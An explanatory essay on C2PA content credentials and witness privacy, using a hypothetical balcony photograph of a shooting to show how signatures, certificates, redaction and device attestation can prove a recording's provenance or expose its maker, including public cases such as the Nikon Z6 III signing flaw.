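# Proving That Photos and Videos Are Authentic Without Exposing the People Who Recorded Them

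## How a signed photograph works and who may want to know who took it

Content credentials are signed records that accompany a photograph, video or sound recording and describe its provenance, meaning what made it, when, and what anyone has done to it since. A phone or camera can create such a record at the moment of capture, and editing software can add to it. Anyone who receives the file can use a checking tool to see whether the record is intact and who signed it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose participants include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Sony, writes the main technical standard, also called C2PA. The standard has become more important as AI systems have made convincing fake pictures easy to produce. It can also endanger people who record abuses by their own government, because the details that would convince a stranger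 that a recording is authentic may also lead the police to the person who made it.

Suppose a resident of a capital city stands on a balcony and photographs soldiers firing on a crowd in the square below. The resident, here called the witness, sends the file to a newsroom abroad, which publishes it. The government says the picture is AI-made and also wants the witness's name. The newsroom now has to convince readers that the photograph came from a real camera while keeping the government from learning whose camera it was. Suppose also that the witness's phone supports content credentials and has them switched on.

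### The cryptographic parts

A hash is a short number that software computes from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing one pixel flips about half of the bits unpredictably, and nobody knows a practical method for finding a different file with the same hash. The newsroom could therefore print the hash of the balcony photograph today, release the picture next year, and let readers confirm that the file had not changed. But if the resident sends the picture through a messaging app that compresses images, the newsroom receives a file with a different hash, even though the picture looks the same.

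Anyone can compute a hash, so a hash alone is no evidence of who computed it. A digital signature provides that evidence using two linked numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer can give to anyone. The signer's device computes a signature *s* from the private key and a hash *h*. To check the signature, anyone with the public key can put it into a verification formula with *h* and *s*. The formula holds only if *s* was computed from that hash with the matching private key. On a well-designed phone, the private key stays in protected hardware and the owner never handles it.

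A public key is only a number, so a reader needs a certificate to know whose it is. A certificate is a signed document stating that a given public key belongs to a given holder, such as a device or an app. C2PA certificates follow the X.509 format, which web browsers use to check websites and which PDF signatures have used since 2000 (C2PA, 2025). The certificate authority that provides the certificate, called the issuer, signs it with its own key, and a higher authority may have signed the issuer's certificate in turn. A validator, the software that checks a content credential and reports the result to a viewer, follows these signatures upward until it reaches an authority it already accepts.

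Those accepted names make up the trust list. C2PA keeps its own list instead of using the browsers' list, and it admits any organisation that runs a certificate authority and meets its policy. A second list covers the authorities that supply trusted timestamps, which are signed statements that certain data existed at a certain time. If the maker of the resident's phone uses an issuer that is missing from the trust list, a validator will report that it does not recognise the signer, even if the signature is mathematically valid. If the government controlled an issuer on the list, it could obtain certificates for cameras that never existed.

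The remaining tool, the zero-knowledge proof, plays no part in an ordinary content credential, but several proposals for protecting witnesses depend on it. It proves that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. If the statement is "a phone with a certificate from an issuer on the trust list signed this photograph", the hidden data is the signature and the certificate. A program runs the usual signature checks on this data and produces a proof that they all passed. Readers can check the proof without seeing the certificate, and somebody who lacks a genuine signature has no realistic chance of producing a proof that passes. The reader learns that some certified phone took the picture, but not which one. An ordinary manifest, by contrast, contains the certificate in a form that any reader can see, including the police.

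### From the balcony to the front page

C2PA's specification, which sets out how the pieces fit together, changes quickly. C2PA issued version 2.3 in January 2026, version 2.4 in April and the current version, 2.5, on 9 October. The specification is still an industry document. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, a security review whose contributors include a researcher at the US National Security Agency, that it is neither a government standard nor an international one. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has been considering a version of it, numbered 22144, on a fast track that leads to publication after a positive vote. In January 2025 ISO's *Authenticity of Information* page listed the text as a draft under enquiry with ISO's members. ASIS&T, a society for information scientists, voted against it that March,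 although its reviewers thought the technical details fine. In July 2026 the project's page at DIN, the German standards body, titled *Authenticity of information*, still showed only a draft.

When the resident presses the shutter, the phone's camera software first writes a set of assertions, each a statement about the file. In a worked example in version 2.3 of the specification (C2PA, 2026), the camera writes one assertion with details of the camera and its GPS location, another with a thumbnail of the image, and a third with the hash that ties the record to the picture. The coordinates would lead the police to the building of somebody taking photos from a balcony, but location is optional. C2PA requires only two of the 20 standard assertions, a list of actions such as "created" or "edited" and the hash, which it calls a "hard binding".

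The software then lists the assertions in a single structure, called the claim, and signs the claim with the phone's private key. The assertions, claim and signature together form the manifest, commonly called a "content credential." Finally, the software embeds the manifest in the image file. A manifest cannot contain a hash of itself, so the hash has to skip the part of the file that holds the manifest. The skipped part is called an exclusion range, and Golaszewski and colleagues showed that it can allow undetected changes when it is larger than necessary.

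If the phone has an internet connection, it can also obtain a trusted timestamp. If the government has shut down mobile data around the square, the newsroom can add a timestamp later, as long as the phone's certificate has not expired. A late timestamp shows only that the photograph existed by the time the timestamp was added. Without a timestamp, the manifest stops validating once the certificate expires.

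At the newsroom, a picture editor crops the balcony railing out of the frame, lightens the shadows and exports the result. Any change to the pixels breaks the match with the phone's hash, so editing software that follows the standard keeps the phone's manifest and adds its own. C2PA advises adding a manifest at significant moments, such as an export, and otherwise as rarely as possible, because signing takes computation and may require online services. The newsroom's manifest contains the list of edits, a hash of the cropped picture and a signature from the newsroom's software. It also contains an "ingredient" assertion that identifies the resident's original as the parent of the published picture. When the software imports the original, it validates the phone's manifest and stores the result.

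The newsroom can use the same step to protect the resident. Redaction removes an assertion, such as the GPS location, and leaves a visible record that somebody removed it. The phone's signature stays valid because it covers the claim, which contains a hash of each assertion rather than the assertion itself. The editor also has to redact the thumbnail, a small copy that the phone made at capture. Otherwise it stays in the phone's manifest and shows the uncropped frame, including the railing.

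A reader who doubts the picture can now open the published file in a validator. The validator finds the active manifest, which is the latest one and here the newsroom's. It checks the signature on the claim and follows the certificate to the trust list. It checks the timestamp and may also check whether the certificate was revoked, meaning withdrawn before its expiry date. Then it checks the assertions and ingredients, and hashes the picture to check whether the result matches the hash in the manifest. If everything passes, the reader sees who signed and what the manifests contain.

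The reader has only the cropped picture, while the phone's hash belongs to the uncropped original, which only the resident and the newsroom have. The reader's validator can confirm that a certified phone signed some photograph, but not that the published picture is a fair crop of it. For that, the reader depends on the newsroom's software having checked the original and on the newsroom being honest about its edits. C2PA openly accepts this arrangement, holding that even where part of a file's history is missing, people can still trust the file based on who signed its active manifest. By the time the balcony photograph reaches the public, trust in it therefore depends largely on the newsroom's reputation. If the government's supporters already regard that newsroom as a foreign propaganda outlet, the cryptography will do little to change their minds. Many readers won't be able to check the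 signature at all, because social media platforms commonly strip manifests from uploaded files.

### A true record of a false scene

Now suppose the shooting never happened. Opponents of the government hire actors, dress some of them as soldiers, hand out blank cartridges, and photograph the scene from a balcony with a genuine phone. The phone records accurate assertions, the hash matches, the signature verifies, and the certificate leads to the trust list, so the photograph passes every check even though the shooting it shows was staged.

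Provenance, the history of the file, is different here from authenticity, which in the ordinary sense means that a recording shows what people say it shows. Golaszewski and colleagues make the same distinction and conclude that C2PA supplies signals about provenance but no proof of authenticity. They add that some of the technology's promoters have blurred the difference in public. C2PA's glossary defines authenticity as a property of digital content, a set of facts that software can cryptographically verify "as not having been tampered with". The staged photograph is authentic by that definition, but a newspaper reader who saw the word on a label would take it in the much stronger, ordinary sense. C2PA does not promise authenticity in that sense elsewhere. Its guiding principles prohibit judgments in the specifications about whether provenance data is "good" or "bad", and its explainer denies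 that credentials are a cure-all for misinformation.

The simplest way to fool a signing camera is to point it at a screen that displays a fake. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* checks that the lens faced a three-dimensional subject and not a flat image, though as of December 2026 the service covers only still photographs. According to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026), Apple published the design of Reference Image in September 2026, and developers worried that a screen could fool it too. This camera mode signs pixel data at the sensor of the iPhone 18 Pro and works outside C2PA. A depth check makes it harder to pass off an AI-made picture shown on a monitor, but it cannot detect a scene staged with actors.

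Provenance still counts as evidence, but how much depends on the accusation. The government in the balcony case has called the picture AI-made. A trustworthy signature from a phone's camera answers that charge almost directly, because it is evidence of how the file was made. A trustworthy time and place would answer the charge that the picture is old or comes from another country's war. Provenance helps only indirectly against a charge of staging, so a government that understood this would make that charge instead. Even then, provenance can establish the time and the square, and investigators can use these to look for other recordings, hospital admissions and people who were there.

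### Who learns what

Four parties come into contact with the balcony photograph after it leaves the resident's hands, and each knows different things. The issuer supplied the certificate for the key that signed the picture. Depending on how the phone maker set up the system, the issuer may be able to work out which device, or even which customer account, the key belongs to. Apple is in a similar position in its own system, where its servers develop the sensor data and add Apple's signature. InfoQ reports the objection that the user's anonymity then depends on Apple's cloud. The publisher, here the newsroom, has the original file with every assertion intact, whatever the resident wrote in the message, and perhaps a name. The viewer can read anything the newsroom left in the published file.

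The state downloads the same file as every other viewer, but it can also order an issuer within its reach to hand over records, press or hack the newsroom, pull data from mobile networks, and search flats that overlook the square. A credential that looks anonymous to a reader in another country may not be anonymous to an investigator who can compare the certificate with the issuer's files. A promise of anonymity therefore means little until someone specifies whom it protects the witness from.

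Identifying the witness is one of two hostile aims, and it can succeed even when the witness has been careful. Masnick (2026), on the technology blog Techdirt, retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a documentary filmmaker wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. She uses C2PA-enabled production software because her distributors require it, and when she installed it, long before, she entered her name, email address and country on the setup screen. The balcony resident could easily have entered the same details on the day of buying the phone. C2PA counts privacy among its design goals and strongly encourages software makers to let people choose which provenance data to include, but each maker decides whether to do so, and what a credential reveals about a person therefore varies.

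The other hostile aim is to fake a record. The government might produce a signed photograph of protesters firing first. It might also send the newsroom a forged atrocity picture with valid credentials, then expose the forgery after publication so that the public doubts the balcony photograph too. A signature can be trusted only if the key behind it is well controlled, and that control has already failed in public. Golaszewski and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a Nikon camera signed an AI-made image.

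Stopping forgers and hiding the resident call for conflicting measures. To stop forgers, an issuer would like to give each device its own certificate, keep good records and revoke a key as soon as someone misuses it, but each of these measures makes the resident easier to trace. The resident is better hidden if many phones produce signatures that nobody can tell apart, but then one stolen key is hard to single out, and withdrawing it may mean withdrawing trust from everyone who shares it. Much of the technical work on anonymous signing tries to reduce this trade-off.

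The newsroom would like to make three claims about the balcony photograph: that a real camera took it, that nobody changed it beyond the edits a newsroom permits, and that it comes from that square on that day. For each claim, it matters whether anyone can prove it, to whom, and how the proof could harm the witness. The resident may be willing to show one trusted editor the untouched original, including its coordinates, but unwilling to show the public more than a cropped picture. A proof that satisfies the editor may therefore be useless to the public, and the government can also see any proof given to the public.

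## What a content credential reveals about the person behind it

Even if the balcony photograph were published with no name anywhere in its file, the police could still use the file to work out who took it. Cryptographers use narrower terms than the everyday word "anonymous" because a signature can hide one fact about the signer and reveal another.

### Anonymous, pseudonymous, unlinkable

A signer is anonymous to an observer who cannot tell which member of some group made the signature. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes a photographer who documents human rights abuses and wants to disclose an affiliation with a news agency such as Reuters, but not a name. The agency doesn't want to be able to identify the photographer either, because a government could then force it to do so.

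A pseudonymous signer uses a lasting label, such as a nickname or a public key, that observers can recognise again but cannot connect to a person. An editor who has checked nine pictures signed with the same key and found them accurate therefore has some reason to trust the tenth. C2PA's guidance for software makers describes a source who generates a certificate without personal details and gives it to a journalist, who adds it to a private list of accepted signers. Other people's validators would still not recognise the signer.

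Two recordings are unlinkable if nobody can tell whether the same person or device signed both. Recordings signed under the same pseudonym are linkable, because a pseudonym is meant to be recognised.

Suppose the resident's phone signs every picture with one key, and its certificate contains no name. Last summer the resident entered a holiday photo in a local newspaper's competition, and the paper put the original file on its website with the resident's name. That file and the picture of the shooting contain the same certificate, so anyone who compares them can learn who photographed the shooting, without help from the issuer or the phone company. A named picture published next year would also identify the resident. Using each certificate for only one picture would break this link.

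### From 1,000 phones to four

The group in the definition of anonymity is called the anonymity set. It contains all the people or devices that could equally well have made a given signature. A larger set protects the signer better, but ordinary facts can quickly shrink it.

Suppose 1,000 phones share one certificate (the numbers here are invented), so a signature shows only that one of them took the picture. The picture shows a famous square, so the police rule out every phone outside the capital, which leaves 250. The manifest gives the phone's model, which matches 20 of the 250. The time when soldiers fired there is public knowledge, and only four of the 20 phones were near the square then. The police would need other records, such as mobile network data, to know where the phones were, but they could search the four owners' homes in an afternoon.

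Only the phone's model came from the manifest. The city and the hour came from the picture and the news, so redacting the manifest could not have hidden them. If the newsroom had left out the model, and phones of every model were equally likely to be near the square, the police would have had 50 phones to look into, and redaction could not have raised that number further. In practice, the four remaining owners may not be equally likely to have taken the picture. If the police had arrested one of them at an earlier protest, they would start with that person.

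The example also understates the resident's risk, because it assumes a shared certificate. If the phone maker gives each phone its own certificate, only that phone could have made the signature, so the anonymity set contains one phone from the start. The resident then stays anonymous only until somebody connects the certificate to the phone's owner.

### Where a manifest can give someone away

Identifying details can appear in the certificate, the claim or the assertions. A newsroom can redact the assertions but not the certificate or the claim.

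Under version 2.3 of C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), the certificate's subject field identifies the signer. For a phone, the subject might be only the name of a camera app, but the X.509 format also allows a person's name. The certificate also has a serial number, which the issuer gives to no other certificate. A renewed certificate gets a new serial number, but if the phone keeps its old key, the public key still links the new pictures to the old ones.

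The claim must name the software that made it. It may add the version, the operating system and whatever else the software's maker chooses, so an unusual app on an outdated phone can stand out. It may also include a human-readable title, and one such as "from our kitchen balcony" would help the police work out where the recording was made. Each manifest also has a unique identifier, so if the published file still contains the phone's manifest, the police can match it to an original they find on a cousin's laptop.

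Location is the obvious danger among the assertions, and the file may contain the coordinates twice. Cameras have long written GPS positions into a photograph's ordinary metadata, outside any manifest. C2PA advises makers to cover that metadata with the hash and also to copy supported values into an assertion that the device signs. An editor who redacts the assertion but forgets the ordinary metadata still publishes the location. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a 2025 review by a non-profit research group, also lists altitude among the recorded values, which might help someone tell whether a person was recording from an eighth-floor balcony or from the pavement.

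A manifest records times to the second, with a time zone. In the invented example, knowing the hour narrowed the search to four phones, and knowing the exact second might narrow it to the one taking a picture at that moment. The make of the camera and the lens narrow the search as the model does. Some cameras also record a depth map, which gives the distance from the lens to each part of the scene and might help somebody work out where the photographer stood.

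A thumbnail can expose more than the uncropped frame, because it is an image file that can contain its own metadata. C2PA asks software makers to check that metadata for personal information. Text that people type can be worse. Many photographers fill in a copyright line once and forget about it. The claim can list such text as "gathered", meaning that the signer does not vouch for it, but any name in it is just as readable.

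The edit history can record which program made each change and when. If the resident brightens the picture on a home computer before sending it, the file may include those details. If the resident pastes last week's picture of the same square beside the new one, the older picture becomes an ingredient of the combined file. C2PA recommends that the software copy the older picture's manifest into that file, which would give the police two sets of details.

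### How identity left the core standard

C2PA originally expected manifests to cover people as well as tools. The first release, in December 2021, allowed the signer's identity to be a pseudonym or "completely anonymous", and C2PA kept that wording through at least version 1.3, in April 2023. In version 1.1, C2PA promised that provenance would let people disclose who created or changed a file, as well as what changed and how. Software could also attach the verifiable credentials (a format for digital identity documents) of the individuals involved.

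C2PA called version 2.0, released in January 2024, "a significant departure from previous versions" and said that the term "actor" no longer represented humans and organisations. A new default trust list covered certificates for hardware and software, and only X.509 certificates could be used for signing. The new version also removed the section on verifiable credentials, the field for naming people in the edit history, and the place for "identified humans" in an assertion's metadata.

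Sources differ on the reasons. ToIP's *C2PA and identity overview* (2024), slides from the Trust over IP Foundation, which works on digital identity, gives length as the first reason. Version 1.4 of the specification ran to 217 pages, and C2PA shortened it by describing only metadata that a machine can attest to. According to the same slides, having the tool sign instead of the person was strong guidance but not a requirement. The World Privacy Forum reports that C2PA wanted to keep the record of how a file was made separate from the record of who made it. It adds that putting identity into C2PA is controversial, partly because C2PA's design goals aim to avoid exposing creators who are at risk.

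The privacy goal in version 1.1 of the C2PA specification listed identity among the information that people should be able to control. Version 2.3 keeps the goal almost unchanged but removes identity from the list. Its introduction no longer promises to disclose who made a file, and the sentence that allowed pseudonymous and anonymous signers is gone. C2PA still discusses both kinds of signer in separate, non-binding guidance for software makers.

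This is an improvement for the resident, because a phone that follows the core standard has no standard field for its owner's name. But a certificate that belongs to one phone is a pseudonym that links the owner's pictures to one another. The owner never chose it and may not know it exists.

Artists and news organisations still wanted their names on their work. A month after version 2.0, a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group, took up the subject. It has been part of the Decentralized Identity Foundation since March 2025. The group's *Identity Assertion* (2024), a draft from April of that year, describes a second signature inside the manifest. The software prepares the other assertions, then lists the ones the named person wants to endorse, which must include the hash of the picture. The person signs this list with their own credential, and the result goes into the manifest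 as another assertion. The device or app then signs the claim as usual. The person's signature confirms that they took part, in addition to the tool's signed record of how the picture came about. Several people can each add an identity assertion to the same file.

The draft calls the link between person and picture "non-repudiable", meaning that the signer cannot credibly deny it later. An illustrator whose work went viral without credit would want such a link, but a witness under interrogation would want to be able to deny it.

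One of the draft's examples is similar to the balcony case. Jane, a human rights defender, films violence at a protest with a device set up to record her professional identity in every file. She sends the footage to a human rights organisation, which checks it, decides that publishing her name could endanger her, and redacts the identity assertion before release. The redaction hides her name from the audience, but not from police who take the device from her on the way home or obtain the unredacted file from the organisation.

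Later drafts add companies called identity claims aggregators, which collect proofs of identity from social media platforms and document-checking services, confirm them and attach them to files. Accepted proofs include government documents such as driving licences. This affects the resident only if somebody has set up the phone to add an identity assertion.

### What redaction leaves behind

To remove the balcony's coordinates, the newsroom's software imports the resident's file as an ingredient, together with the phone's manifest. It then deletes the assertion that contains the location, or overwrites its contents with zeros and keeps the labelled container. It lists that assertion's address in its own claim, and C2PA strongly recommends that it also record the removal in the edit history. Then it signs the claim. If the picture has not changed, the software writes an update manifest, which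 adds statements without a new hash of the picture.

The software removes whole assertions rather than single values. If the phone stored the coordinates and the camera model in one assertion, the software removes both, and the newsroom has to restate the camera model in its own new assertion.

Readers can see what kind of data is missing, because the address includes the assertion's label. C2PA did this deliberately, so that people and software can judge whether the removal was acceptable. The government's supporters will also judge for themselves when they see a photograph marked "metadata removed". The hash of the deleted assertion stays in the phone's claim. Nobody can turn a hash back into coordinates, but somebody who already suspects what the missing data was may be able to confirm it. Software can prevent this by mixing random bytes, known as salt, into the assertion before hashing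 it, then deleting the salt along with the data. The specification makes salt optional.

C2PA forbids redacting the edit history, which it considers essential for understanding a file's past, and the hash of the picture, which validators need to check the file's integrity. Redaction also works only on assertions, so it leaves the phone's claim, signature and certificate untouched. The newsroom can remove the coordinates, the thumbnail and any identity assertion, but the published file will still match the holiday photo.

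To break that link, the newsroom has to remove the phone's manifest. C2PA generally advises against replacing a file's manifests but accepts that a publisher may want to remove all details of capture and editing and leave only its own manifest. The reader then has no evidence that a phone signed the picture, and if someone claims the picture is AI-made, the newsroom can offer only its own assurance that it isn't.

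If the newsroom's software uses one of the two older kinds of ingredient assertion, the redacted manifest fails validation, and a careful newsroom may look careless or dishonest.

Redaction also changes only the copy being edited. The original stays on the phone and in the newsroom's archive, and its manifest may also be in a repository, an online store that keeps manifests in case a platform strips them from the file. Repositories can match a picture by an invisible watermark or by a fingerprint computed from its appearance, so a search may return an earlier manifest that still contains the redacted data. C2PA acknowledges this risk and recommends that repository operators tell creators about it and let them withdraw entries. It also advises against storing manifests on distributed ledgers, which are shared databases from which nobody can delete anything.

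### Encrypting instead

A phone could protect the location earlier, by encrypting it before signing. C2PA has no standard assertion for this, but its guidance explains how a phone maker could define one, with a label that begins with the maker's internet domain. The phone encrypts the coordinates so that only the newsroom can read them, stores the result under the new label, hashes it and signs the claim. The editor decrypts it and sees coordinates that the phone signed. Everyone else sees the encrypted data, its size and its label.

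C2PA notes that the maker can choose a label that conceals what kind of data is inside, but the domain name at the start of the label is harder to disguise. If only a few hundred people in the country use a particular secure camera app, its name in the label narrows the group of people who could have made the recording, even if nobody decrypts the data.

Encryption helps where redaction can't, for instance when the police intercept the file on its way to the newsroom. But the encrypted coordinates remain in every copy. If the government gets the key in five years, by hacking the newsroom or through a court, it can read them from a file it downloaded today. The newsroom can avoid this by decrypting the assertion, noting the location and then redacting the assertion before publication. Some proposals would also let the newsroom prove that the hidden coordinates lie within the city. The certificate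 remains readable in all of these cases.

### Who decides what goes in

C2PA presents all of this as voluntary, and the specification's introduction has included the term "opt-in" since the early versions. But the wording about control has weakened. In versions 1.1 to 2.0, C2PA stated that creators and publishers "always have control over whether provenance data is included" and over which pieces. In versions 2.2 and 2.3, it "strongly encouraged" software makers to offer control over "certain" provenance data.

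A technical document cannot deliver the guarantee in the older sentence. C2PA acknowledged this in September 2025, when it explained that the specification does not define how tools implement it in practice. The newer wording is more accurate, but it leaves the resident with only a recommendation to the phone maker.

The World Privacy Forum reached a similar conclusion after studying the specifications and developers' public discussions and interviewing people who had worked with C2PA. It found that C2PA's user experience guidance requires products to get clear consent from creators before collecting data, but that C2PA could not enforce this. It also stressed that a viewer may get just a short label, while every system that handles the file is meant to have access to all the unredacted metadata.

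C2PA wrote in its own assessment of possible harms, cited in the review, that using its tools "may result in human rights violations". It described governments that issue digital certificates to all citizens and, if the signing software doesn't protect privacy, use them to suppress speech or persecute journalists. A technical expert who had tried C2PA on an election observation mission described "the threat of persecution through metadata" that can identify a particular smartphone and its owner.

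The evidence comes from documents and interviews, so it shows what a credential can record but not how often products on sale expose someone. The research ended in mid-2025 and did not assess the conformance programme that C2PA opened that June, so its point about enforcement may be out of date.

The warning about files without credentials matters more to the resident. The Forum found that missing metadata can lower trust in a file, which puts pressure on people to opt in. Commercial partners can add to that pressure. In Masnick's account, the filmmaker's distributors required the software. If the resident had switched credentials off before stepping onto the balcony, the police would have had no certificate to compare with the holiday photo, but the newsroom would also have had no signature to show when the government called the picture AI-made.

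## Proving that a real camera made the recording

If the balcony photograph reaches the newsroom with its signature intact, the signature supports the claim that approved software signed the file with a key held in approved hardware. This device claim is narrower than what the newsroom will want to tell readers, which is that a camera made the picture.

Before a phone signs anything, the sensor sends its readings to the main processor, where software corrects them and builds the picture that the camera app hashes. Evidence about the signing key and the app covers the end of this process. It gives weaker assurance about what happens between the sensor and the app, and none about what was in front of the lens.

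C2PA's specifications don't close that gap. Golaszewski and colleagues find only two security claims in them, that validators can detect tampering with a credential and that they can detect changes to certain parts of the file. A fake signed with a genuine phone would pass both checks. Evidence that a camera was involved has to come from the phone's hardware and from whoever examined the hardware's evidence before issuing a certificate.

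### From start-up to certificate on a Pixel 10

Suppose the resident owns a Pixel 10, a Google phone released in August 2025. Google's *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) explains that the phone relies on device attestation to obtain its certificates. Device attestation is evidence from the phone's hardware that a signing key sits in a genuine device running approved software.

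The proof begins when the resident turns the phone on. Each stage of the start-up measures the software that comes next, using a scheme called DICE that Google supports in the phone's main processor. If somebody has replaced part of the operating system, the measurements change, and the phone should no longer be able to produce the same evidence as an unmodified one.

The camera app then needs a signing key. A separate security chip, the Titan M2, generates the key pair and keeps the private key inside. The app can request a signature from the chip but cannot read the private key. The chip is certified under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, and received the scheme's top grade for resisting attack.

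Along with the new key, the phone produces a signed description of how it was created. The description covers whether the security chip generated the key, whether the phone securely booted a version of Android certified by Google, and how recent the system's security patches are. It also identifies the app that requested the key and the developer's signing certificate for that app. A copycat app that called itself Pixel Camera would have the wrong certificate.

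The phone sends this description and the public key to Google's issuer. If the issuer verifies the details and finds the app on its register, it returns a C2PA certificate for the key. When the resident presses the shutter, the app builds the manifest and the chip signs it.

A reader's validator receives the C2PA certificate but not the description behind it, so the reader has to trust that Google checked it. Google also designed the phone, develops the operating system and wrote the camera app, so a reader who accepts a Pixel's device claim relies on one company at every step.

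The description also dates from when the phone requested the certificate, so it may miss later problems. Lynch and Hanna acknowledge that the security of any claim depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system, and therefore on up-to-date patches. A year later, Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, published an AI-made image that verified as an unedited Pixel Camera photograph, and argued that Google has no realistic way to fix the underlying weakness in existing phones. The newsroom therefore can't present a Pixel signature as proof that a camera took the picture. The signature is still evidence, because most fakes don't have one, but a determined forger could get one.

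### Signing at the sensor

Apple designed Reference Image, the iPhone 18 Pro's signing mode, to protect image data between the sensor and the app. Apple (2026) argues that if a system signs a picture only after processing it, an attacker can feed false pixel data into the path from the sensor, or take over the operating system and replace the picture before it is signed. In Apple's mode, the sensor restarts into a special state, signs its readings immediately, and prevents its own firmware from altering them.

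To get a viewable picture from the raw readings, the photographer can choose to "develop" them. The phone then sends the signed readings to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers, which check the sensor's signature, confirm that the sensor and the phone belong together, do the minimum processing, and add Apple's signature. The servers can check the pairing because each sensor generated its own key on the production line and Apple certified the public half, as Sam Gregory of WITNESS explains in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026). Gregory considers Apple's method the most reliable way to capture images so far. He is well informed but sympathetic, since Apple briefed him before the launch and he has campaigned for such features for more than a decade.

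*Signing Right Away* (2025) proposes a similar design within C2PA. The readings travel along a protected hardware path to a secure part of the processor, and the manifest includes statements about how the device protected them. A reader could then see evidence about the whole route from sensor to signature, instead of only its last step. This is a research design, and the resident can't buy a phone that uses it.

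### Who awards the assurance levels

Readers can't inspect a phone's security, so C2PA grades products. Its Conformance Program, which opened in June 2025, covers the products that create credentials, the validators that read them and the issuers. C2PA publishes a list of those that pass. The programme also took over the trust list, which until then had been unofficial and maintained internally, according to C2PA (2025).

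A company that wants its camera or app on the list fills in a document about the product's security. The *C2PA conformance program*, a guide from the Adobe-led Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes content credentials, says the document must cover how the product generates and stores keys and how it guards against misconfiguration and abuse. The product then receives an assurance level, a rating of how confident others can be that the claims it signs reflect its intended behaviour.

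The C2PA conformance program has two levels. Level 2 requires stricter controls than Level 1, including protection in hardware, according to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate authority SSL.com. Pixel Camera holds Level 2. Lynch and Hanna wrote in September 2025 that Android apps were the only mobile apps that could reach Level 2, and that Google was helping C2PA define higher levels with protection deeper in the hardware.

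Google sits on the steering committee of the body that graded its app, though C2PA calls the programme unbiased. The level also applies to the product and guarantees nothing about the particular phone on the balcony. It did not stop Buchanan's image from passing verification.

### Which cameras sign

In the summer of 2025, few people outside newsrooms could sign a photograph as they took it. *Google brings Content Credentials to phones for the first time* (DPReview, 2025) reported that Nikon and Sony offered their signing features only to news agencies. Sony had just announced the PXW-Z300 as the first camcorder to record C2PA credentials in video, but it was also for news organisations. Leica was the exception because it built a dedicated chip into some models, which The Phoblographer pointed out made the feature available to any buyer.

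Signing has since become available to more photographers. Nikon added it to the Z6 III, a mirrorless camera, on 27 August 2025. The service was aimed mainly at media organisations and creators, but owners who registered with Nikon's cloud service could request a certificate, though not necessarily in every country (Nikon, 2025). Sony now sells individual photographers a signing licence for cameras in its Alpha and Cinema Line ranges for $24.99 a year.

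The Pixel 10's camera app attaches a credential to every JPEG photograph, with no request or licence needed. Bray (2025) noted in slides for a conference of the press standards body IPTC that this was "Not optional!" A resident with that phone could not simply have switched credentials off before stepping onto the balcony. Apple's mode is optional and works only with the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026) reported launch restrictions in China and the EU.

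Someone who registers for a Nikon certificate or buys a Sony licence is in the company's customer records before taking a signed picture, whereas a Pixel owner gets the signing feature with the phone.

### A genuine phone pointed at a screen

Suppose the government's forgers make a picture of protesters firing first, display it on a good monitor and photograph the monitor with an untouched Pixel 10. The phone started up properly, the app is the real one, and the key never left the security chip, so the claim that a real device took the photo is true even though the scene it shows is fake.

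Signing at the sensor doesn't prevent someone from photographing a monitor, because the monitor's light did reach the sensor. Apple also runs a fraud check that uses an AI model to score whether the raw readings have the physical characteristics of Apple's sensors. A photo of a monitor taken with an ordinary iPhone would presumably pass, since the sensor is genuine. Gregory notes that Apple's paper doesn't specify whether the check also looks for photographed screens, and that independent capture apps have checked for them for some time.

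Sony's check for a three-dimensional subject is aimed at this trick, but Sony sells the product, so an editor would want to see independent tests before relying on it. The check suits a witness because a reader needs only its result, not the depth data. Sony's reports show that result, and photographers choose much of what else appears, though some items are compulsory. To get a report, photographers must upload the picture to Sony.

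No depth check would expose the staged shooting, and Sony notes in its reports that they don't verify whether claims about what a photo shows are true. *Semantic Non-Assembly* (2026), a research paper on a privacy design that includes a registry of device credentials, states the same limit and adds that a device record does not cover what happened to the file after capture.

### The Nikon Z6 III

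The screen trick leaves the camera working as its maker intended, but in September 2025 a Nikon camera signed pictures it was not meant to sign.

Adam Horshack, a photographer, owned two Nikon Z6 III cameras and had enabled signing on only one. He showed that an ordinary shooting mode on that camera accepted an image from the other one, and that the camera then signed the result as its own photograph. The picture consisted of the words "Hacked by Horshack!" in red. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* reported that the picture passed the Content Authenticity Initiative's online checking tool.

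Horshack exploited a fault in Nikon's firmware without breaking any cryptography. The certificate was genuine and approved firmware did the signing, but that firmware treated an image from outside the camera as one the camera had captured. In the following weeks, Horshack got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. The signed picture was an exact digital copy of the AI image, so it would have had none of the marks that photographing a screen can leave.

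PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* reports that Nikon confirmed a fault on 4 September and announced the next day that it had suspended the service. After the suspension, cameras could not get new certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing pictures until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud. Later that month Nikon emailed its users that it would invalidate every certificate issued from the launch to the suspension, and that the credentials on pictures signed with them no longer counted as proof of provenance. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* called the episode a setback for a company that had presented the feature as a key step against misinformation.

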